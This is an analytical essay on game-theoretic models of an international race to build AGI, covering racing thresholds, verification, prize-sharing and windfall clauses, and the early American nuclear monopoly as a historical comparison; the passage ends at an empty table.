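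By the same arithmetic, a believable promise to share would be very valuable. In the first table, c is 10 and B is 20. If the winner handed over 16 of its 100, the payoffs would be 84 and 36, the threshold would fall to 9.6, and mutual restraint would become an equilibrium. But nobody can make the winner share.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the loser's fate, using a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less a country needs to fear a catastrophe for a pause to be worthwhile. The paper also drops the assumption that the two countries are evenly matched. In its model, a country can either pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or race, with a 15% risk.

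When the two countries are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. If the expected harm is great enough, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. Between these extremes, each pauses only if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues find a different outcome when one country is well ahead. The leader, confident of winning and afraid of catastrophe, pauses, and the country behind then races because it sees a chance to overtake. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it for safety.

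### Why playing many rounds may not help

The threat of punishment in later rounds can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both will cheat in the last round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since both will cheat then anyway, they also have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

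The race to AGI has no known last round, but the round in which AGI arrives settles almost everything. In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, in which case the countries collect the profits from ordinary AI and play again. If AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs described above and the game ends, with no later round in which to punish the winner.

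Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country picks a pace and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Let C be a country's profit in each round without AGI if both hold back, and F its profit if it accelerates while its rival holds back. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The term in square brackets is the gain from accelerating in the one-round game, which was 6 when c was 10. The right-hand side is how much more a country earns per round by holding back. If p is 0.9, an average of nine rounds pass without AGI, and holding back has to earn at least 0.67 more in each to make up for the gain of 6. If p is 0.5, the average is one round, so holding back has to earn at least 6 more per round. If p is 0.1, it has to earn at least 54 more.

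Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round. Holding back may well earn less than accelerating before AGI arrives, since companies with better models tend to attract more customers. In that case C − F is negative, and restraint fails at every value of p.

Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation is generally easier when p is high, but the inequality supports this only in the prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, the bracket is −14, and a low p makes restraint easier. At p = 0.5, countries would hold back even if accelerating earned them up to 14 more per round. If the danger of hurrying outweighs the prize, countries have more reason to be careful when AGI is imminent.

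So far neither country reacts to what the other does. Abraham and colleagues then consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If the profits from ordinary AI are left out, their condition for restraint simplifies to

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country that cheats now gets a head start for only one round, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round. After that its rival accelerates too, and the cheat loses c whenever AGI arrives. With c at 10, neither country gains by cheating as long as p is above 0.375, even though the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser faces subjugation, with B at −100, p has to be above 0.75.

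Retaliation can therefore protect an agreement if it comes before AGI. A round in this model is effectively the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. AGI probably won't arrive first if that takes a month, but it might if a government can hide an accelerated programme for two years.

The value of p presumably also falls as research accumulates, though Abraham and colleagues hold it constant. If both governments could foresee a date after which retaliation would come too late, both would accelerate from that date on, whatever had happened before. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither would then lose anything by cheating just before that date, and restraint would unravel as it does when players know which round is the last. Uncertainty about how close AGI is may give some protection against this.

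*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Two firms choose their speed from moment to moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

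If the risk of disaster is low, the firms race, and both earn more than they would by keeping to the pace of safety research. If it is high, a race is no longer an equilibrium, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, though both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety. In one example, safety advances at half the top speed, and a firm's profit depends twice as strongly on its own progress as on its rival's. The intermediate range then runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1, so the firms could end up in a race that neither wants even when the risk is nearly twice the level at which restraint first becomes possible.

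In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a race can sustain an agreement because no firm ever wins outright. A firm that cheats still has to compete with a retaliating rival until disaster strikes. If AGI gave the first firm a lead that no rival could contest, the threat would no longer deter cheating. The result therefore counts against the claim about exclusive access only if competition continues after AGI.

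Secrecy weakens the threat even when the race has no finish line. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can then race unobserved during the delay and keep the lead it builds. At intermediate risk, firms hold back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models, which would in effect shorten the delay.

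Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less optimistic about repeated play. In Root's one-round game, the United States and China would both see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes, and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to more countries, and systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

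A large shared danger can make restraint possible in both Root's model and that of Abraham and colleagues, but repetition can help restraint in one and hurts it in the other. In Root's model, sabotage is a trap that both countries would rather escape, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the threat of sabotage as a way to keep the peace.

### Whether it helps to know how far a rival has got

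*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more information about rivals can make everyone less safe, even though it should make everyone safer if retaliation depends on noticing what a rival is doing. In the paper's model, each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

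Armstrong and colleagues' formulas can be applied to two teams that each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, with abilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own ability or the other's, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own ability, the chance is 33%. If each knows both abilities, it is 42%.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is usually less likely when each team knows only its own ability than when everyone knows everything. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When abilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The exception is a race between less hostile teams in which ability matters little. If hostility is halved and abilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67%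 when everyone knows everything and 78% when each team knows only its own ability.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so a slightly weaker state sometimes wins. They find that public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge unless small leads nearly always decide the race. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when states discover they are close.

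Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. Because the United States didn't know the Soviet Union's real strength, it built missiles as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates the opposite effect, in which learning about a rival's progress intensifies the race. Eisenhower saw how close the competition was and hurried a satellite project that he had not treated as urgent. These cases make both effects plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they don't show which effect is more common.

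The balance may also change as AGI gets closer. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, when American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and a small lead seemed much more likely to matter. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing progress becomes riskier as developers grow surer of how to build AGI.

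This is a problem for a treaty, but it may not rule one out. Inspectors need to establish whether a country is keeping to the agreed pace, not announce how close it is to AGI. In practice, though, it may be hard for them to learn the first without also learning the second.

A modest improvement in monitoring could leave two wary rivals worse off. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can stop racing but can't restart. If each knows the other is rational and sees immediately when it stops, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, they may race until disaster. But if each firm is only moderately confident that its rival would ever stop, faster news gives each more reason to wait for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. This problem disappears once news travels fast enough.

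### Where the numbers would come from

Models like these can show which assumptions lead to a race, but they don't supply the values of A, B and c, and small differences in those values can change the answer. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good, a loss of 1,000, the threshold of 16 is reached when hurrying adds 1.6 percentage points of risk. If the loser faces subjugation, the threshold is reached at 4 points. A government would have to know the added risk to within a couple of points to be sure which game it was playing.

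Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Those answers concern the dangers of advanced AI as a whole, whereas c depends on how much danger hurrying adds. If a catastrophe were just as likely at a careful pace, c would be zero whatever the surveys found.

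Much of the disagreement over racing is about these quantities. *Against racing to AGI* contends that advocates of racing underestimate the dangers and may overestimate the benefits of winning, which amounts to a higher c and a smaller A − B. Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage would put A − B much higher. Whether a higher c discourages racing is also open to dispute, since in Tan's model a larger shared catastrophe makes rivals more willing to race.

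The two governments also have to agree on the risks and rewards, as Abraham and colleagues assume they do. If, in the original example, the United States put c at 30 and China put it at 10, China would prefer to accelerate whatever the United States did. If the United States realized this, it would accelerate too, because by its own estimate that would leave it with 30 instead of 14. It would join the race even though it was the more worried country and still saw the same danger. It might do better to show China the evidence that worried it, including any accidents it would rather keep secret.

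## What changes in the model when no second strike is possible

In most of the models so far, rivals who fear a catastrophe enough can hold back. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that a catastrophe that would strike everyone deters nobody, however terrible it is. Tan, who studies finance, starts from investment theory, in which a firm facing great uncertainty should usually wait because it may learn enough to avoid an expensive mistake. Yet the United States and China are both speeding up, even as leading figures in the field warn that AGI could go disastrously wrong. Tan argues that they do so because waiting doesn't protect either side from the other's mistakes, and because the loser of this race, unlike a nuclear power under attack, can't strike back.

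### Why the catastrophe drops out

Two countries are each deciding when to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game ends. Five quantities determine what they get:

- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- I is the cost of building and deploying it, which only the leader pays.
- π is the chance that the AGI turns out to be safe.
- D is what a catastrophe costs each country if it doesn't.
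- S is the follower's share of V, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

The leader's expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower has deployed nothing, but a catastrophe hurts it just as much. A country would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F. Since (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, it cancels, and the country races as soon as V is above

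I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This racing threshold doesn't contain D, but D still affects whether deployment is worth it. The leader gains only if L > 0, which requires V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). The two countries together gain only if L + F > 0, which requires V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π. D is doubled here because a catastrophe would hit both countries.

Say that I is 1, S is 0 and π is 0.8. The remaining 20% is roughly the chance of catastrophe that Tan reports Dario Amodei and Elon Musk as having given. The thresholds are then:

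| V must be above this for | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| A profit for the leader | 26.25 | 251.25 |
| A benefit to both countries together | 51.25 | 501.25 |

If AGI is worth 10 and D is 100, the leader's expected payoff is −13 and the follower's is −20. Each country would rather lose 13 than 20, so each tries to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the racing threshold and the profit threshold, where countries race at a loss, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range, from 25 when D is 100 to 250 when D is 1,000.

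Tan's paper gives the wrong condition for this region to exist. The printed version requires D to be greater than (πV(1 − 2S) − I) / (1 − π), which depends on V. At V = 100 that would mean a D above 395, yet the region from 1.25 to 26.25 is there when D is only 100. The profit threshold is in fact above the racing threshold whenever

D > SI / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

as long as S is below one half. If the follower gets nothing, any catastrophe at all is enough.

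Tan also assumes that π rises as safety research continues. Suppose AGI is worth 16 and each year of research halves the remaining risk. Without a rival, a country would have to wait about three years before deployment became profitable. With a rival, the racing threshold drops below 16 after about 34 days, and both countries then rush to deploy a system with a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe. Few governments would knowingly do that, so the model's assumptions about the rival deserve close scrutiny.

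### The nuclear comparison

Tan made the same case to a wider audience in the Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026). The essay calls the time in which one side can act without fear of reprisal the "monopolist interval". Tan thinks this interval was effectively zero in 1960, because enough American submarines and missile silos would have survived a Soviet attack. Wohlstetter, writing in 1958, was much less sure that the United States could retaliate. Tan expects the interval to be almost endless with AGI, because the winner could lock its rival out of the rival's own military networks before the rival knew the race was over.

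In the paper, Tan puts the nuclear case into a formula. A country is considering a first strike. V is now what it would gain by winning, π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, and D is the cost of retaliation if it doesn't. A country that waits survives and gets 0. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I at 1 and D at 100, the threshold falls steeply as a disarming strike becomes more likely:

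| Chance that a first strike disarms the rival | V must be above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 100% | 1 |

In the last row the rival can't retaliate, so D drops out and the attacker only has to recover I. This row isolates the effect of losing the second strike. Whether AGI could bring any country near that row depends on whether its rival's arsenal would survive a first strike.

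An attacker who is certain to disarm its rival never suffers D. A country that deploys AGI suffers D in one case out of five, but D still drops out because the country expects the same risk if it lets its rival deploy. Tan's argument assumes both that the loser can't retaliate and that an accident would harm everyone.

Adding retaliation to the AGI model separates the two. Suppose the rival will deploy if the first country doesn't. In one version, the loser of the race has a 90% chance of retaliating against a safe deployment, at a cost to the winner of 100. With the other numbers unchanged, the racing threshold is:

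| | An accident harms only the country that deploys | An accident harms both countries |
|---|---|---|
| The loser can retaliate | 116.25 | 91.25 |
| The loser can't retaliate | 26.25 | 1.25 |

Losing the second strike lowers the threshold by 90, whether an accident would harm everyone or only the careless country. Making the accident global lowers it by another 25. Tan's result of 1.25 depends on both changes. If the loser couldn't retaliate but an accident would harm only the careless country, fear of an accident would still hold countries back until AGI was worth 26.25. If the loser could retaliate but an accident would harm everyone, fear of retaliation would hold them back until it was worth 91.25. That second figure overstates the effect of deterrence, though, because a threat to retaliate would be hard to believe.

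Tan's nuclear formula also assumes that a country that waits is safe because its rival waits too, whereas the AGI formula assumes that the rival deploys. Suppose instead that a nuclear power is sure its rival is about to attack, and that either side's first strike has a 10% chance of disarming the other. The country then faces a 90% chance of D whether it strikes or waits. If being disarmed counts as 0, as losing the AGI race does in Tan's model, D cancels out and the threshold for striking falls from 910 to 10.

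Most of the difference between 910 and 1.25 therefore comes from what each country expects its rival to do. The second strike still matters because it gives each side a reason to expect the other to wait, and without it they need another reason.

### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

Deterrence could come from the danger of AGI itself. If AGI is worth 10, a country that deploys expects to lose 13, while a country that waits loses nothing if its rival also waits and expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys. Waiting is therefore better unless the country thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. If the damage from a catastrophe, D, is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected loss is 193 from deploying and 200 from waiting while the rival deploys, so waiting is better unless the rival is more than 96.5% likely to deploy. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter countries, as long as they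 aren't certain that their rival will deploy.

Tan's model and the RAND model lead to the same conclusion on this point under the same assumption about the rival. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, too, the shared cost drops out only when the rival accelerates. Katzke and Futerman start from much the same premise as Tan but reach a more hopeful conclusion, because they compare racing with cooperation as well as with coming second.

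*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely doom must be for mutual restraint to become an equilibrium. In its model, a country that builds superintelligence alone is certain to win, and nothing happens if nobody builds. If doom would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom must be above 10%. This is essentially Tan's profit threshold without the cost of investment.

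The harm from losing doesn't affect that figure, because nobody loses if nobody builds AGI. But it matters a great deal in the RAND model, where one country gets AGI even if both hold back. An agreement to stop therefore needs less mutual fear to hold than an agreement to slow down, provided each side can tell whether the other has stopped.

Each country still has a reason to expect its rival to deploy sooner or later. In Tan's model, the value of AGI changes over time. If both countries expect it to reach 26.25, each expects the other to deploy at that point, so each would do better to deploy just before, losing almost nothing instead of 20. But the rival can work this out too and plan to deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning repeats down to a value of 1.25. Restraint breaks down as it does in a repeated game when the players know which round is the last.

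This unravelling happens only if each country can deploy just before the other. In the example where AGI is worth 16 and each year halves the risk, suppose the rival will deploy after three years. A country that could only beat it by a full year would expect −14 from deploying at two years and −12.5 from letting the rival deploy first at three, so it would rather come second. A very large D also makes the unravelling less likely to start. With D at 1,000, AGI would have to be worth over 250 before anyone expected to profit from deploying.

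Success in safety research can also give a country reason to deploy alone. If AGI is worth 10 and D is 100, deploying alone would become profitable once π passed about 92%, so the country would accept up to an 8% risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Its rival would have to expect that. The threat of retaliation doesn't necessarily weaken as AGI becomes safer, since a country with a perfectly safe AGI could still have reason to fear a missile.

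Tan thinks that inspections would help while AGI is far off. If a country could verify that its rival was years away from being able to deploy, it could ignore the racing threshold and wait until deployment was profitable. When AGI is close, Tan expects the same information to cause a sprint, because a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. As a remedy, Tan proposes combining inspections with a share of the prize for the loser.

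Tan presents the current acceleration as evidence for the model, but it is consistent with both the suicide region and a stag hunt in which nobody trusts anybody. It is also consistent with governments thinking the risk is small. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, the profit threshold in the example is only about 2.

Company leaders' statements point a little more towards the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. One would expect worried players in a pure stag hunt to say this. The evidence would be stronger if any of them had slowed down first.

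### Making the leader pay for an accident

Because D cancels when both countries bear it, Tan looks for a cost that only the leader would bear. Before deploying, a country or company would hand a large sum to an independent custodian, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. It would get the money back after a safe deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

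If P is the size of the deposit and S is 0, the racing threshold becomes

(I + (1 − π)P) / π

In the example, a deposit of 50 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 13.75. Raising it to 51.25, where the two countries together break even, requires a deposit of 200, or 2D. The deposit must be twice D because the decision to race leaves out both countries' losses, including the leader's own.

Under this formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but Tan's text says the leader forfeits it for any uncertified deployment, whether or not harm follows. If forfeiture is certain, a much smaller deposit has the same effect. In the example, the deposit would be 40, which is twice the expected loss from a catastrophe instead of twice the full loss. That could make the scheme less impractical, but somebody would have to estimate π to set the amount.

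Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of 2D if D meant the destruction of civilization. Nobody would be left to collect it after such a catastrophe either, so a missing certificate has to trigger the penalty. Tan thinks the scheme best suits severe accidents that people would survive, and that even a deposit well below 2D would help. But a leader might accept losing the deposit in exchange for total dominance.

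A deposit has one advantage over a promise, because the winner has already handed it over. A government could require one from companies under its control, though this might slow them down relative to foreign competitors. Nobody can require one from the United States or China, so they would have to agree on a custodian that both trusted. Even then, a country with a decisive strategic advantage could take the money back, or might no longer need it. The deposit therefore deters only a leader who expects money and courts to still matter after AGI.

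### Sharing the prize

Tan would also give the follower part of the prize, which makes coming second less bad. In the example, S has to reach 0.488 to stop countries racing too early. All three thresholds are then 51.25, so the leader deploys only when this benefits both itself and the two countries together. The required share is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

The share the follower must receive to prevent racing approaches one half as D grows. Smaller shares have little effect: giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the racing threshold only from 1.25 to 2.5, and giving it 45% raises the threshold only to 12.5. In the RAND example, the winner had to give up just 16 out of 100 to make mutual restraint possible. The share must be far larger in Tan's model because fear of catastrophe has already cancelled out, so sharing has to remove nearly all the reward for coming first.

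The result is also very sensitive to mistakes about D. If D were 1,000, the right share would be 0.499, about one percentage point higher, but a share of 0.488 would leave the racing threshold at 51.25 instead of the required 501.25. Tan therefore suggests erring towards a more generous share, because waiting too long does limited harm, while the harm from deploying too early may be unlimited.

As a way to share the prize, Tan suggests a windfall clause, which the paper describes as a treaty mechanism. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose something different, a voluntary promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous future profits for the benefit of humanity. The rate depends on how large a company's profits are compared with the world economy:

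| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. Giving all of this to the leader's rival would raise the racing threshold in Tan's example from 1.25 to about 1.55. Even a company whose profits equalled gross world product would owe only 46.8% of them, less than Tan's formula requires. The money is also meant for people everywhere, so a rival government might receive little of it.

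The time to ask companies to sign the clause is before anyone knows who will win, because signing is cheap while a windfall is unlikely. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' assumptions, a company with a 1% chance of making those profits would give up about $650 million in expected present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

A smaller share can help if companies can choose how careful to be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams trade safety for speed. Suppose two firms know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and each considers a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.375, which means a 62.5% chance of disaster.

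If both have pledged half the prize to good causes, and think that money going to those causes is only 20% as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level rises to 0.675. Its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.61 despite the donation, because the prize is more likely to survive. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.075 to about 0.34.

Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from the clause when the competition is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn how they compare with their rivals. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that it wouldn't bind some firms while leaving others free. But these results assume that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings, and O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause probably can't by itself stop a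 company from deliberately ignoring it.

A winner might not even have to break the law to escape the Windfall Clause. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher points out that people have to write the clause now, on a small budget, and that it would later have to withstand "a multi-trillion dollar search for loopholes". By then, the company might have new leaders who never wanted to make the promise. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* adds that the law may not offer a satisfactory remedy if a developer breaches the contract. Careful drafting could help, for example by naming a single recipient with a strong reason to sue.

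All this assumes that the winner is a company that still has to obey a court. If the winner is a state, a promise to share runs into the commitment problem. Tan's formula gives the amount the winner would have to share, but not a reason for the winner to share it. A windfall clause is more believable for a company that has large profits and is subject to a functioning government, but such a company is also less likely to have left its rivals with nothing.

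### Whether a warning disaster would stop the race

Tan predicts that both governments would keep racing after a serious but survivable AI accident, unless it led regulators to impose liability or prize sharing. Tan's examples include a financial crash set off by a trading system and an AI that balances an electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals. Such an accident might persuade both governments that D is higher than they thought, but D isn't in the racing threshold. Many people expect instead that the accident would frighten countries into cooperating, as Chernobyl alarmed people about nuclear power.

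It could even make them race harder. Tan extends the model to a country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The benefit of leading then grows by

D × (π of its own AGI − π of the rival's AGI)

which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a country puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, the premium is 10 when D is 100. The racing threshold falls to −11.25, so the country would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy. The same formula works in reverse: if the country thought its rival's AGI had a 90% chance of being safe, its racing threshold would rise to 13.75.

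Tan's prediction about accidents is right if each country is sure that its rival will deploy. Otherwise an accident can make a large difference by changing what countries believe about π. Suppose AGI is worth 10 and an accident lowers both countries' estimate of the chance of safety from 80% to 40%. The racing threshold rises only from 1.25 to 2.5. But deploying now carries an expected loss of 57, compared with 60 for letting the rival deploy, so a country has reason to hold back if it sees at least a 5% chance that its rival will do the same, down from 35% before the accident.

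A public accident would also affect what each country expects of the other, since each would know that the other had seen it. Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could provoke a public backlash that stalls development and shrinks the first-mover advantage.

The effect of an accident would depend on whom people blamed. If an accident in China made American officials put the safety of Chinese AGI at 60% while still putting their own at 80%, they would expect to lose twice as much as before by waiting while China deployed. The United States would then have to be at least 67.5% sure that China would hold back, up from 35%. If the officials concluded that their own AGI was just as dangerous, they would need much less trust than before. An accident is therefore more likely to slow the race if both countries trace it to a flaw in methods they share than if one blames the other's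 carelessness.

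## The American nuclear monopoly as a test case

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for exclusive access to AGI, and Shulman and Armstrong compare AI with it. They think that the leader in a fast intelligence explosion could preserve its monopoly with much less spending and loss of life than it would have taken the United States to preserve its own.

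The Americans shared very little with anyone, even Britain, whose scientists had helped them build the bomb. They also didn't use the bomb to conquer anyone, although their own weakness may explain that just as well as restraint.

### Shutting Britain out

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. In 1940 two émigré physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would be enough for one, and by September 1941 Churchill and his chiefs of staff had backed the project. Roosevelt then proposed a joint effort. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. A year later the Americans had overtaken them and were reluctant to let them join. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early research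 was "a dwindling asset".

At Quebec in August 1943, the United States and Britain agreed to pool their work and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue "full collaboration" after the defeat of Japan until both chose to end it. In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

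These promises had little effect after the war. Roosevelt had told nobody in his government about the Hyde Park agreement. When the British asked for help with a plutonium reactor, Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. Arneson, a State Department adviser, set out the dispute in a memorandum (*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). American officials also argued that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which might disrupt the talks there on controlling the bomb.

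In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. It made passing on restricted data, civilian as well as military, punishable by death. McMahon's original bill had left open the possibility of exchanging scientific information with other countries, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped those who wanted secrecy. One president had made promises to Britain partly in secret, the next read them narrowly, and the Act overrode them, so the promises could fail without anyone acting in bad faith.

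Britain could still bargain with the American monopolist because it had a claim on scarce uranium, but it won only modest concessions. Under a 1946 arrangement, it received half of the new uranium ore, more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the British gave up most of the ore and their right to be consulted about using the bomb, in return for technical information in nine agreed areas. According to Arneson, the Americans were then less forthcoming than the British had hoped. By late 1949 the United States had what it wanted from the deal. The exposure in February 1950 of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for Moscow, ended what little chance remained of a joint programme.

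The British had meanwhile decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said, "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly." They wanted to deter the Soviet Union, but they also feared that the United States, which was less exposed to attack, might rashly start a war. They tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in May 1957.

Cooperation resumed in 1958, after the launch of Sputnik made Americans feel vulnerable. Congress changed the law to allow close cooperation with countries that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons on their own, and the United States and Britain signed an agreement on July 3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. The United States therefore shared most freely with an ally that no longer depended on it for the bomb. If a holder of AGI followed the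 same rule, it would share nothing with the countries that most needed access.

### The Baruch Plan and who had to go first

The Americans also offered to give up the monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority published a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had helped to write. The committee thought inspections alone would never be enough, so it proposed an international authority that would own all the uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the scheme collapsed.

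That last provision partly addressed the commitment problem, because it relied on the plants' locations rather than on promises. But the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and the plan set no date for ending their production.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's representative at the United Nations, presented a tougher version in June. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto to protect them, and he wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, reports that Gromyko would consider ways of enforcing a ban only after it was in force.

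| | What would happen first | What would happen later |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The Soviet Union reveals its resources and accepts international control | The United States gives up its bombs |
| Gromyko Plan | The United States destroys its bombs within three months | Countries agree on how to check that nobody makes more |

Each government was asking the other to give up its protection first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies. Baruch wanted them to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. If the Americans then pulled out, they would keep both their bombs and what they had learned about the Soviets. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post that compares the episode with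 superintelligence, calls the American offer a ["pinky promise"].

Inspections made matters worse for Moscow because they could reveal targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Gromyko's sequence instead put the risk on the United States, which would have disarmed while the Soviet army stayed where it was and before anyone could detect a secret Soviet bomb programme.

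The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none. Poland abstained and Gromyko refused to take part, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

The talks on international control might have failed even with a better sequence of steps. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail.

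Even so, distrust of the other side's promises seems to have been one of those reasons. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his.

### How strong the monopolist was

The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker in its early years than the word "monopoly" suggests. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives lower bomb counts than the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

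| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (NRDC) | Total explosive power in megatons (Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
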